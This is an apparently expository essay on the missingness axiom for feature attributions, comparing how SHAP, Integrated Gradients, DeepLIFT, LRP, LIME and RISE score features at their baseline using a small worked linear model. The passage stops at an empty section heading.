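# Missingness as a Faithfulness Test for Feature Attributions

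## Feature attributions, baselines and what counts as a false positive

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine learning model a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The inputs, called features, might be an applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review. If a bank's model rejects an applicant, an attribution might give −3 to her debts and +1 to her income, meaning that her debts lowered the model's output more than her income raised it.

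Missingness requires a feature attribution to give a score of zero to any feature that is missing from the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states it as one of three properties that an attribution should have. The requirement seems weak, since an absent feature can hardly have contributed to the output, but other researchers have read it as a test of whether the scores match what the model does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classes a nonzero score for a missing feature as a false positive. How much the test can show depends on what "missing" means, which is far from obvious for most models.

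### Replacing what cannot be removed

The natural way to find out what a feature contributed is to remove it and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing explanation methods that use some form of this idea. But most models, as Lundberg and Lee note, cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. A model is a function with a fixed number of inputs, and it usually can't compute an output if one of them is blank. For example, 2·x1 + 3·x2 has no value until x2 has one, and an image classifier needs a number for every pixel.

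One way around the problem is to train another model without the feature and compare the two predictions. This does remove the feature, but a full comparison needs a model for every subset of the features, which means more than a million models for twenty features. Each retrained model also differs from the one whose prediction needs explaining, and it may compensate for a missing feature by relying on another that the original hardly used.

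Most methods therefore keep the model and change the input. The baseline is the value, or set of values, that replaces a feature when a method treats it as absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggests a black image for image networks and a zero embedding vector for text models, where zeros replace the numbers that represent a word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices: the population average, a sample from the training data, or something specific to the input type, such as a blurred copy of the image.

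The second reason for a baseline is that a contribution is a comparison, which would be true even if models could accept blanks. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that one can ask how far each input is responsible for an output only after specifying what the input should be instead. To say that the applicant's debts lowered her score, we have to compare them with something, such as having no debts or having the debts of an average applicant. These two baselines can give her debts quite different attribution scores.

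### The Shapley value

Given a baseline, the value function v(S) defines the model's output when only the features in S are present, for any set S of features. In the simplest version, the features in S keep their real values, the others take their baseline values, and v(S) is the output the model returns. If the baseline is a set of values, v(S) is the average output over that set.

Scoring each feature by the drop in output when it alone is set to its baseline doesn't work when features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two features, a·b, where both equal 1 and each has a baseline of 0. Setting either one to its baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the two scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

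The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players of a game, and in attribution the features take the place of the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when the feature joins the features already present, taken over all the orders in which the features could join. As a formula:

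φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. The first bracket is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey read as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when features are added in random order. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S.

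In the product model, features a and b can join in two orders. When a joins first, the output stays at 0, and when it joins after b, the output rises from 0 to 1, so a scores 1/2. So does b, and the scores add up to the prediction minus the output at the baseline, a property called local accuracy. Sarpong and Commey, from whom this example comes, then change only the baseline, to 1 for a and 0 for b. The scores become 0 and 1, because a already has its baseline value and only b separates the baseline from the input. (They compute this second case with Integrated Gradients; the Shapley formula gives the same numbers.) Neither answer is a mistake, because the two cases compare the same model's prediction with different baselines.

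### Faithfulness and its two errors

People can find an attribution convincing even when it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. The paper's example is a system with an added component that writes a justification for each decision, trained on justifications that people wrote. The component learns to produce what a person would have said, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the model computed. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the lung in a chest X-ray will seem convincing to a radiologist, even if the classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the film.

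Faithfulness is hard to check because a model's decision process is not directly observable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, reports that researchers usually use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey summarise, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. If two methods rank the features so differently, plausibility is a poor way to choose between them, so some check of faithfulness is needed.

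Subhash and colleagues sort many of the proxies by the kind of error they are meant to catch. A false positive is a nonzero score, positive or negative, for a feature that did not matter to the prediction. A false negative is a zero score for a feature that did matter. Which error does more harm depends on how the attributions are used. A patient trying to lower her cardiac risk, or an applicant hoping to get a loan next time, will act on the listed features, so a false positive leads her to change something that doesn't affect the output. For a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, false negatives are generally worse because they may hide a discovery, while she can use her knowledge of the field to weed out false positives.

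Under a literal reading of these definitions, a score of 0.001 for a feature that did not matter is as much a false positive as a score of 5. Subhash and colleagues observe that, in practice, there is often no obvious threshold between important and unimportant scores. Missingness is appealing partly because it uses exact zero, so nobody has to choose a threshold. The problem is that "did not matter" can mean several things.

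### Three ways for a feature to be irrelevant

A feature may be absent from a particular input. For example, a review may not contain the word "terrible", though the same model may react strongly to that word in another review. Absence in this sense is specific to each input, and identifying it requires deciding what counts as absent.

A model's function may also ignore a feature. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this the global functional null if changing the feature's value in any input leaves the output the same. They also define a local version, in which the output is insensitive to the feature only near one input. For example, if a credit model uses savings only when income falls below some threshold, savings are locally null for a high earner but not globally null. Neither definition depends on the data, so both can be checked from the model's formula alone.

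Finally, a feature may be unrelated to the true label, the outcome that the model tries to predict. This is a property of the data, and a model may use the feature anyway. For example, a model trained on too few examples might put weight on applicants' shoe sizes, which have no connection with repayment. A faithful attribution should then give shoe size a nonzero score, because the model used it. Raskutti and colleagues again distinguish two versions. A feature is marginally null if it is statistically independent of the label, and conditionally null if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide.

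Missingness concerns only features that are absent from the input. Giving a score of 10 to a feature that is present but that the model ignores would not violate it. Missingness also doesn't depend on whether a feature is related to the label.

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows that the senses can differ even in a simple model. The model has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It returns the first and ignores the second, but in the data the second is always a copy of the first. Suppose both are 1. One possible value function is the average output given the values of the features present, the version Lundberg and Lee proposed for SHAP, their attribution method. If the copy is added before the first feature, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, because the first feature must also be 1. If the copy is added second, the expected output doesn't change. The copy's Shapley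 value is the average of these two changes, 1/4. Another value function draws values for the absent features without regard to the ones present. The copy then never changes the expected output, so its Shapley value is 0.

Janzing and colleagues regard the copy's score of 1/4 as a flaw, since the function does not depend on the copy. If the purpose is to explain the function, they are right and the score is a false positive. Someone who wants to know which features carry information about the output could still defend the score. Missingness cannot be used to choose between these views, because the copy is present in the input.

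### A small model

A model with three features is enough to keep all of these distinctions in view:

f = 2·x1 + 3·x2

The third feature, x3, is part of the input, but the function ignores it. All features are 0 or 1, and each is 1 half the time. In the data x3 always equals x1, while x2 is independent of both. Only four inputs ever occur, all equally often:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
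| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The average output is 2.5. The case to explain is x = (1, 0, 1), where the output is 2.

Feature x3 is present, with the value 1, but the function ignores it. Suppose that the model is perfect, so the label always equals the output. The label then averages 3.5 when x3 is 1 and 1.5 when x3 is 0, so x3 is marginally related to the label. It is conditionally null, however, because x1 and x2 already determine the label. The same is true of x1, even though the model uses it, because x1 adds no information about the label once x2 and x3 are known. A nonzero score for x3 is therefore a false positive if "did not matter" means that the function ignores the feature, but it may be reasonable if the phrase means that the feature carries no information.

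The difficult case is x2. The function uses it, with the larger of the two weights, and it is related to the label on either definition, but its value here is 0. One can argue that x2 should score zero because 3·0 adds nothing to the sum and the whole output of 2 came from x1. It is equally arguable that the prediction falls below the average because x2 is 0, since half of all inputs have x2 = 1 and changing x2 to 1 here would raise the output to 5. On that view, a score of zero would be a false negative.

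Missingness requires a score of zero for x2 only if a value of 0 means that x2 is missing. If x2 records whether a review contains a certain word, 0 means the word is absent. If it records whether an applicant has ever repaid a loan, 0 is information that the bank probably cares about. The function is the same in both cases, so we can't determine from the function alone whether x2 should get a score of zero.

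## The missingness axiom and its role in the SHAP uniqueness proof

The function alone doesn't determine whether x2 is missing, so an explanation method needs a separate record of which features are present. Lundberg and Lee state the missingness axiom using such a record, the simplified input x′. It has M entries, one for each feature, and each entry is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing. A feature whose value is 0 can still have a 1 in x′.

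### From marks to scores

A model can't take a list of marks as input, so Lundberg and Lee add a mapping, h_x, that turns marks back into feature values. A mark of 1 keeps the feature's value from x, the input to explain, and a mark of 0 swaps in a replacement. One of their examples is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input. For text, LIME's mapping restores a word's original count for a 1 and sets the count to zero for a 0. For images, a 0 replaces a patch of pixels with the average of neighbouring pixels. The simplified input x′ has to map back to the real input, so h_x(x′) = x.

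Other patterns of marks, written z′, describe the same input with some features switched off. Take x = (1, 0, 1) in the small model, with a baseline of 0 for every feature. The pattern (0, 1, 1) maps to the input (0, 0, 1), which gives an output of 0, and the pattern (1, 0, 0) maps to the input (1, 0, 0), which gives an output of 2. Across all eight patterns, the output is 2 if the first mark is 1 and 0 otherwise. These outputs are the value function in another notation, since each pattern specifies a set S of present features.

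The explanation is a second, simpler function that takes the marks as its input:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here φ₀ is the output with no features present, and each φᵢ is the attribution score of feature i. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations have this form an additive feature attribution method, and they show that six existing methods belong to the class. For the small model, g(z′) = 2·z′₁ matches the output on every pattern. No choice of scores gives a match on every pattern for the product a·b. The product is nonzero only when both features are present, but a sum of this form that is 0 on the other three patterns is also 0 when both are present. Since some error is unavoidable, further conditions are needed to determine the patterns on which g must match the output.

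### Three properties and a theorem

Local accuracy requires g to match the model's output at the input to explain:

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ

Missingness applies to any feature that the simplified input marks as missing:

x′ᵢ = 0 ⇒ φᵢ = 0

Consistency compares two models, f and f′. If switching feature i on raises the output of f′ at least as much as it raises the output of f, whichever other features are present, then the feature's score must be at least as high for f′ as for f. For example, increasing the weight of x1 from 2 to 4 must not lower its score when x1 is 1 and its baseline is 0.

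According to Theorem 1 of Lundberg and Lee, only one additive explanation has all three properties for a given mapping h_x, and its scores are the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey point out that the theorem leaves the choice of value function open, so two people who replace absent features differently can get different scores, each unique for its own value function.

The theorem adapts a result from game theory. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy three axioms. Two resemble local accuracy and consistency, and the third is symmetry, which requires equal scores for features with interchangeable roles. Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry out, arguing that it is redundant in their setting.

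A counterexample shows that symmetry isn't redundant, at least for the three properties as stated above. Suppose a method always adds the present features in the same fixed order, scores each by the change in output when it is added, and gives missing features zero. The scores add up to the total change in output, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because if a feature's contribution is at least as large in one model as in another for every pattern, it is at least as large for the one pattern the method uses. But if a is always added before b, the method assigns 0 to a and 1 to b for the product a·b, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. The theorem therefore also needs symmetry between present features. Missingness cannot replace it, since both features of the product are present.

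### What missingness adds to the proof

Missingness deals with a different gap. Suppose the simplified input for x = (1, 0, 1) is x′ = (1, 0, 1), so that x2 counts as missing. With a baseline of 0, local accuracy becomes:

2 = 0 + φ₁·1 + φ₂·0 + φ₃·1

The formula multiplies the score of x2 by zero, so the score could be 7 or −1000 and the sum would still be right. Consistency doesn't determine the score either, because a method could give 7 to every missing feature in every model, and this score would never fall when the model changed. Without missingness there would be infinitely many solutions, with the same scores for present features and arbitrary scores for missing ones.

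Lundberg and Lee say that missingness is required to adapt the Shapley proofs to additive methods. The original proofs did not need it because efficiency, the game-theoretic version of local accuracy, sums all the players' scores. The problem arises only when a list of marks can leave some scores out of the sum.

The theorem's formula seems to have been written without much thought for inputs with missing features. It sums over patterns contained in x′, but its weights depend on M, the number of all features. The printed weights also contain a slip, since they are the weights for sets without feature i, while the patterns that matter in the sum include it. Even with the correct Shapley weights, x1 would get a score of 1 when x′ = (1, 0, 1), because the two relevant weights are 1/3 and 1/6 and both changes in output are 2. The scores would then add up to 1 instead of 2. Replacing M with the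 number of present features corrects this and changes nothing when every feature is present.

### Why the axiom rarely applies

In an ordinary input, every feature is present. An applicant has an income, a level of debt and a savings balance, so all three features are marked 1. Missingness applies only to features marked 0, so when there are none, any scores satisfy it, including random ones.

Christoph Molnar makes this point in the *SHAP* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He notes that every feature of the instance being explained should be marked 1 (present), that ordinary Shapley values don't include missingness as a property, and that Lundberg calls it a "minor book-keeping property". Molnar adds that, in practice, missingness matters only for constant features. The likely reason is that SHAP usually replaces an absent feature with values from the data. If a column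 has the same value in every row, the replacement equals the original, so the feature could be marked as either present or missing.

Missingness also doesn't distinguish between the methods that Lundberg and Lee discuss, since all six satisfy it. Their criticism of methods not based on Shapley values therefore concerns local accuracy and consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced a fast way to compute Shapley values for decision trees, calls missingness "a trivial property satisfied by all previous explanation methods".

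The axiom can still constrain the attributions if someone chooses to mark a feature as missing. Consider a review that doesn't contain the word "terrible". Under LIME's mapping, a 1 restores the word's original count, which is zero, and a 0 sets the count to zero, so both give the same review. The small model has the same ambiguity when its baseline is 0, since (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) both map to x = (1, 0, 1). Missingness requires x2 to have a score of zero under the second marking but doesn't constrain its score under the first. The condition h_x(x′) = x permits both markings, so whether the axiom applies depends on a choice that neither the model nor the data determines.

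### Three readings of "missing"

The presence reading follows Lundberg and Lee's wording and applies missingness to features marked 0 in the simplified input. Later papers have kept this reading, including *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which repeats the original formula. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) describes the same idea, but writes z′ᵢ = 0 where the original has x′ᵢ = 0. Taken literally, this would force every score to zero, because every feature is switched off in some pattern z′. The accompanying words, "already missing", make clear that missingness concerns features absent from the input at the start, not features that the method switches off temporarily to compute a score.

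The baseline reading applies missingness to features whose value equals their baseline. Sarpong and Commey adopt it in their survey, where φᵢ = 0 whenever xᵢ = x′ᵢ. The notation is easy to misread because x′ is the baseline in their survey but the list of marks in the original paper. They still attribute the uniqueness theorem, with missingness in this form, to Lundberg and Lee. This form of the axiom applies to more cases, because an input can have every feature present and still have several at their baseline values.

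The zero reading applies missingness to features whose raw value is the number 0. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combine it with the baseline reading in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*. Their definition requires a score of zero for features equal to the reference input (their term for the baseline) if the method uses one, and for features equal to 0 if it doesn't. They acknowledge that the original version of missingness had no reference inputs. Their own attribution method, CAFE, uses one and satisfies the property because each score contains the factor xᵢ − x_ref,ᵢ, which is zero when the two values are equal.

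With a baseline of 0, the baseline and zero readings select the same features, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them. With other baselines, the two readings select different features. The table gives the Shapley values for x = (1, 0, 1) in the small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, with all three features marked as present. Because the model is a weighted sum, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its baseline.

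| Baseline | Scores of x1, x2, x3 | Zero required by the baseline reading | Zero required by the zero reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | x2 | x2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, −3, 0 | x1 and x3 | x2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1, −1.5, 0 | none | x2 |

The scores satisfy the baseline reading in every row. They violate the zero reading in the last two, where x2 has a nonzero score although its value is 0. The presence reading places no constraint on the scores in any row, because all the marks are 1. Whether a method "satisfies missingness" can therefore depend on the reading, even when the scores are the same.

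### Why a feature at its baseline scores zero

For Shapley values with a single fixed baseline, the baseline reading is not an additional assumption. It follows from the null player axiom, one of the conditions that Shapley used in his original characterisation. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, state the axiom for features: if a feature contributes nothing to each submodel it enters, its Shapley value is zero. In terms of the value function:

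v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S without i ⇒ φᵢ = 0

The words "for every set" make this condition demanding. In an example from Fryer and colleagues, three passengers share a taxi, and the homes of the first two lie on the way to the third's. The fare is 3 for the first passenger alone, 7 if the second rides without the third, and 10 whenever the third is in the taxi. The first passenger adds nothing once either of the others is on board, but she isn't a null player because she adds 3 to an empty taxi. Her Shapley value is 1, since she joins first, and so adds 3, in a third of the possible orders.

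Let b be the baseline and suppose that xᵢ = bᵢ. For any set S without i, the model computes v(S) from an input in which feature i has the value bᵢ, and v(S ∪ {i}) from an input in which it has the value xᵢ. The two inputs agree on every other feature, so they are identical and v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). Since this is true for every S, feature i is a null player and its score is zero.

In the proof, x2's contributions are all zero because its value and baseline are both 0, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. This would be true whether x2's weight were 3 or 3,000. The argument doesn't depend on the Shapley weights either, so it also applies to the fixed-order method and any other method that averages a feature's contributions.

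The proof requires a single baseline. If the baseline is a set of values, v(S) is an average, and a feature's value can't equal every member of the set unless they are all the same. For weighted sums with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the formula φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), so a feature at its average value scores zero. This doesn't always hold for other models. Suppose a model squares its only feature, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. An input of 0 equals the average, but the average output is 2/3 and the output at 0 is 0, so the feature scores −2/3. When replacements come from the data, the proof still works for a feature that has the same value in every row, which is the constant feature in Molnar's remark.

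Lundberg and Lee do not list the null player axiom among their properties, but it follows from local accuracy and consistency if we add symmetry and mark every feature as present. In a model that always returns the same output, all features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Local accuracy makes those scores sum to zero, so each is zero. A null player in any other model contributes nothing, just as it would in the constant model. Consistency, applied in both directions, then requires its score to be the same in both models, so it is also zero. With a single baseline and every feature present, the axioms other than missingness therefore already give the zeros that the baseline reading requires.

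The null player axiom also plays a substantial role in Shapley's own proof, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The proof begins with games that have value 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. The product a·b, with both values 1 and both baselines 0, is such a game. The null player axiom gives zero to everyone outside the group, and symmetry divides the total of 1 equally among the members. Every other value function that starts at 0 is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity (the requirement that the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the individual games' scores) determines the rest.

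### Features that the model ignores

Missingness doesn't imply the null player axiom. In the small model with a baseline of 0, x3 is present with the value 1, so none of the three readings of missingness applies to it. The null player axiom still requires its attribution to be zero, since a feature the model doesn't use can't change this value function.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Sensitivity(b), an axiom for such features, alongside Integrated Gradients. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, it requires a score of zero for a feature on which the function does not mathematically depend. Raskutti and colleagues call this property the global functional null. Sensitivity(b) applies to x3 at every input and with every baseline, but never to x2, because the function uses x2 even when x2 is 0.

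The null player axiom covers features that never change the value function, whereas Sensitivity(b) covers features that the model ignores. If absent features are replaced with fixed values, or with values drawn independently of the present features, a feature that the model ignores is always a null player. It may not be one if v(S) is the expected output given the present features, as the example from Janzing and colleagues showed. In the small model, x3 then scores 1/2, because it raises the expected output by 1 if it joins before x1 and by 0 if it joins after. This score satisfies the null player axiom, because x3 changes the value function, but it violates Sensitivity(b).

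Some papers use the name "missingness" for these other requirements. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) lists the null player axiom under that name and refers to the original SHAP paper for the proofs. *T-Explainer* (2024), which presents a gradient-based explanation method, defines missingness as a score of zero for a feature with no impact on the model's decision. Here, "no impact" means that the output doesn't vary when only that feature changes, so the partial derivative is zero.

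SHAP can violate this last version of missingness while satisfying the one defined in the SHAP paper. In the credit model that uses savings only below an income threshold, savings are locally null for a high earner, so the definition in *T-Explainer* requires a score of zero. But if the baseline income is below the threshold, savings can change the output when income is absent, so their Shapley value may be nonzero.

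## How each attribution method gives a missing feature zero

With a single baseline, the Shapley value of a feature at its baseline is zero because replacing the feature changes nothing. Many other attribution methods also give it zero because they multiply by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is zero. Methods without this factor can give a large score to a feature whose value is 0. The small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 at x = (1, 0, 1), is useful for testing this because x2 has the value 0 and the larger weight.

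### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a model is the list of rates at which the output changes as each feature increases. Plain gradient attribution, also called saliency, uses these rates as the scores:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the small model, the rates of change are the weights, so the scores are (2, 3, 0) at every input. Feature x2 gets the highest score although its value is 0. The formula has no baseline, and a score is zero only if the output is locally flat in that feature.

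Variants of the plain gradient don't restore the missing factor. SmoothGrad averages the absolute gradient over noisy copies of the input, which again gives (2, 3, 0). VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over those copies. The gradient of a weighted sum is constant, so VarGrad gives (0, 0, 0), which satisfies every reading of missingness but provides no information about the model.

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

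φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The scores are now (2, 0, 0). A feature with the value 0 always scores zero, provided its gradient is finite, so the method has a built-in baseline of 0. The scores therefore depend on how the data are coded. Suppose the dataset stores x2 as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and the model subtracts 1 before applying the weight. The predictions don't change, but x2 now has the value 1 and scores 3.

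Integrated Gradients makes the baseline explicit:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The baseline is b, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. With a baseline of 0, the factors xᵢ − bᵢ are (1, 0, 1), and multiplying them by the gradients (2, 3, 0) gives scores of (2, 0, 0). With the mean baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the factors are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the scores are (1, −1.5, 0).

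These two sets of scores use different baselines. The zero baseline gives an output of 0, so (2, 0, 0) explains why the output is 2 instead of 0. Since x2 is 0 in both the input and the baseline, it explains none of the difference. The mean baseline gives an output of 2.5, so (1, −1.5, 0) explains why the output is 0.5 lower than that. x1 is above its mean, which adds 1, and x2 is below its mean, which subtracts 1.5. The plain gradient's scores, (2, 3, 0), predict how much the output would rise for each unit added to a feature, without using a baseline.

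The factor xᵢ − bᵢ gives a missing feature zero even when the model is sensitive to that feature. In the product model a·b, with both values 1 and a baseline of 1 for a and 0 for b, the gradient with respect to a is b. This gradient rises from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline to the input, so it averages 1/2. Feature a still scores zero because its factor is 1 − 1 = 0.

This guarantee depends on the straight line. Sarpong and Commey give a general formula for methods that follow some other path γ from the baseline to the input:

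φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

The factor is now γᵢ′(α), the speed at which feature i moves along the path. It is zero throughout only if the feature never moves, but a curved path may take a feature away from its baseline value and back. For the product model with the same baseline, consider a path that lowers a from 1 to 0, raises b from 0 to 1, and then returns a to 1. The output changes only in the last step, so a scores 1 and b scores 0. On the straight line, a scores 0 and b scores 1. Both paths satisfy local accuracy, but the curved one attributes the entire change in output to a, even though a is at its baseline value in the input.

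Such detours could happen in Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. A pixel may have the same brightness in the blurred copy and the original but a different brightness in between, in which case the formula does not guarantee a score of zero.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) were both designed for neural networks, and both pass scores backwards from the output to the inputs. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input r, which is its baseline. A feature's score is

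φᵢ = mᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ)

where the multiplier mᵢ is the change in output that DeepLIFT attributes to each unit of change in the feature. In a linear layer, the multiplier from an input to a neuron is the weight between them. Multipliers combine like derivatives: DeepLIFT multiplies them along each route through the network and adds the results. For the small model they are (2, 3, 0), so DeepLIFT gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients for either baseline.

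The last step must multiply by the feature's distance from its reference. The formula printed in Sarpong and Commey's survey instead multiplies the multiplier between a feature and a hidden neuron by the neuron's whole contribution to the output. Suppose one hidden neuron computes 2·x1 + 3·x2 and passes the result on unchanged, with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a reference of 0 for both. The neuron contributes 2, so the formula would give x2 a score of 3·2 = 6. Replacing the neuron's contribution with its multiplier, which is 1, and then multiplying by x2's distance from its reference gives the correct score of 3·1·(0 − 0) = 0.

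LRP starts with the model's output, calls it relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the inputs. Its basic rule, the z-rule, divides relevance in proportion to each neuron's contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between i and j. If input i is 0, every zᵢⱼ is 0, so that input receives no relevance. In the small model, the contributions to the output are (2, 0, 0), so x1 receives all the relevance, 2.

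The z-rule fails if the contributions to a neuron add up to zero, because the formula then divides by zero. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid this, and the γ-rule increases the positive contributions. Both rules leave a contribution of zero unchanged, so an input of 0 still gets a score of zero. According to Sarpong and Commey, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in a network of ReLU neurons (which replace negative sums with 0) without constant terms.

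Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron set to 0. This can differ from using a reference input of 0, because constant terms can activate hidden neurons even when all inputs are 0. For example, if the small model had a constant term of 4, its output would be 6, and the z-rule as written above would assign all 6 to x1, even though setting x1 to 0 would lower the output by only 2. The score of x2 would still be zero, so checking missingness would not reveal the problem.

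### LRP rules that can score an input of 0

LRP's users often choose a different rule for the first layer, where the neurons are the features themselves. The w²-rule, meant for inputs without fixed bounds, replaces the contributions with squared weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²) · Rⱼ

The formula no longer contains the value xᵢ. In the small model the squared weights are 4, 9 and 0, so the output of 2 is divided into 8/13 (about 0.62) for x1, 18/13 (about 1.38) for x2 and 0 for the third feature. Feature x2 receives the larger share even though its value is 0 and the whole output came from x1.

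The z-B rule is meant for pixels, whose values lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h. It replaces each contribution zᵢⱼ with

xᵢwᵢⱼ − l·wᵢⱼ⁺ − h·wᵢⱼ⁻

where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, this expression is the weight times the pixel's distance from l, and for a negative weight it is the weight times the distance from h. The same pixel can therefore have two baselines, black for some neurons and white for others.

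With feature values between 0 and 1, the small model's scores remain (2, 0, 0) because neither of the weights it uses is negative. If the weight of x2 were −3, the output would still be 2, but the adjusted contributions would be 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, so the rule would assign 0.8 to x1 and 1.2 to x2. A black pixel can therefore get the highest score in an image under the z-B rule and exactly zero under the z-rule, so the claim that LRP satisfies missingness is meaningful only if it specifies the rule for the first layer.

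### Occlusion and Shapley values with one baseline

Occlusion replaces a feature and measures the drop in output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

If xᵢ = bᵢ, replacing the feature with its baseline doesn't change the output, so the score is zero. With a baseline of 0, the small model's scores are (2, 0, 0). With the mean baseline, replacing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 1 and replacing x2 raises it from 2 to 3.5, so the scores are (1, −1.5, 0).

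For images, occlusion usually covers a patch of pixels at a time, so a score of zero is certain only if every pixel in the patch already has its replacement value. Suppose we cover the small model's features with zeros, two neighbours at a time, and give each feature the average score of the patches that include it. Covering x1 and x2 lowers the output by 2, while covering x2 and x3 changes nothing, so x2 scores 1, but only because it is next to x1.

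Occlusion's formula is also one of the terms that the Shapley value averages, the one in which feature i is added after all the others. The other terms are also zero when feature i equals its baseline value. An example in the SHAP documentation shows how this works. Its model adds 10 to a weighted sum of four features, and its single reference is all zeros. The code makes 16 copies of the reference, one for each set of features, and fills in each copy with the real values of the features in its set. If a feature's real value were 0, filling it in would leave the copy unchanged.

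### LIME and other methods that sample patterns

The SHAP example uses Kernel SHAP, a method that obtains Shapley values from a regression. LIME uses a similar regression. It samples patterns of marks z′, computes the model's output for each, and chooses the explanation g that minimises

Σ π(z′) · [f(h_x(z′)) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z′) is larger for patterns closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations. The formula has no factor that becomes zero at the baseline, so whether a missing feature scores zero depends on how LIME marks it.

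LIME marks a word that doesn't appear in a review as 0. It makes its samples by switching off words that are present, so the missing word is 0 in every sample and its score has no effect on the fit. Either penalizing nonzero scores or leaving the word out of the explanation then makes its score zero. Lundberg and Lee can therefore list LIME among the methods that satisfy missingness.

A feature marked as present may still have the same value as its replacement. In a photograph, for example, a patch of even blue sky hardly changes when LIME replaces it with the average of its neighbours. The model's output doesn't depend on the mark of such a feature, but the regression can give it a score anyway. Take the product a·b with both values 1 and both baselines 0, and add a feature c that already has its baseline value. Suppose that LIME samples these four patterns with equal weights:

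| a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the regression fits these outputs perfectly by giving c a score of 1 and everything else 0, because c is present in this sample exactly when a and b are both present. A larger sample would usually reduce the error, and with all eight patterns weighted equally, c would score zero. In general, c scores zero if its mark is unrelated to the marks of the other features in the weighted sample. It also scores zero if the other features' effects simply add up, as in the small model, provided there is no penalty and the sample is varied enough to determine every score.

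Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's weights with weights that make the regression return exact Shapley values if it includes every pattern. In that case, c gets a score of zero. But with only the four patterns above, Kernel SHAP would make the same mistake as LIME.

RISE, an image method, is not designed to give missing features a score of zero. It switches features on and off in random patterns and scores each feature by the model's average output over the patterns in which that feature is on. With a baseline of 0 and each feature switched on half the time, the small model's scores are about (2, 1, 1). Features x2 and x3 score 1 because x1 is on in half of the patterns that include them. The scores still rank x1 first, which is enough for a heatmap, but a nonzero score does not necessarily mean that the feature contributed.

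### Background data instead of one baseline

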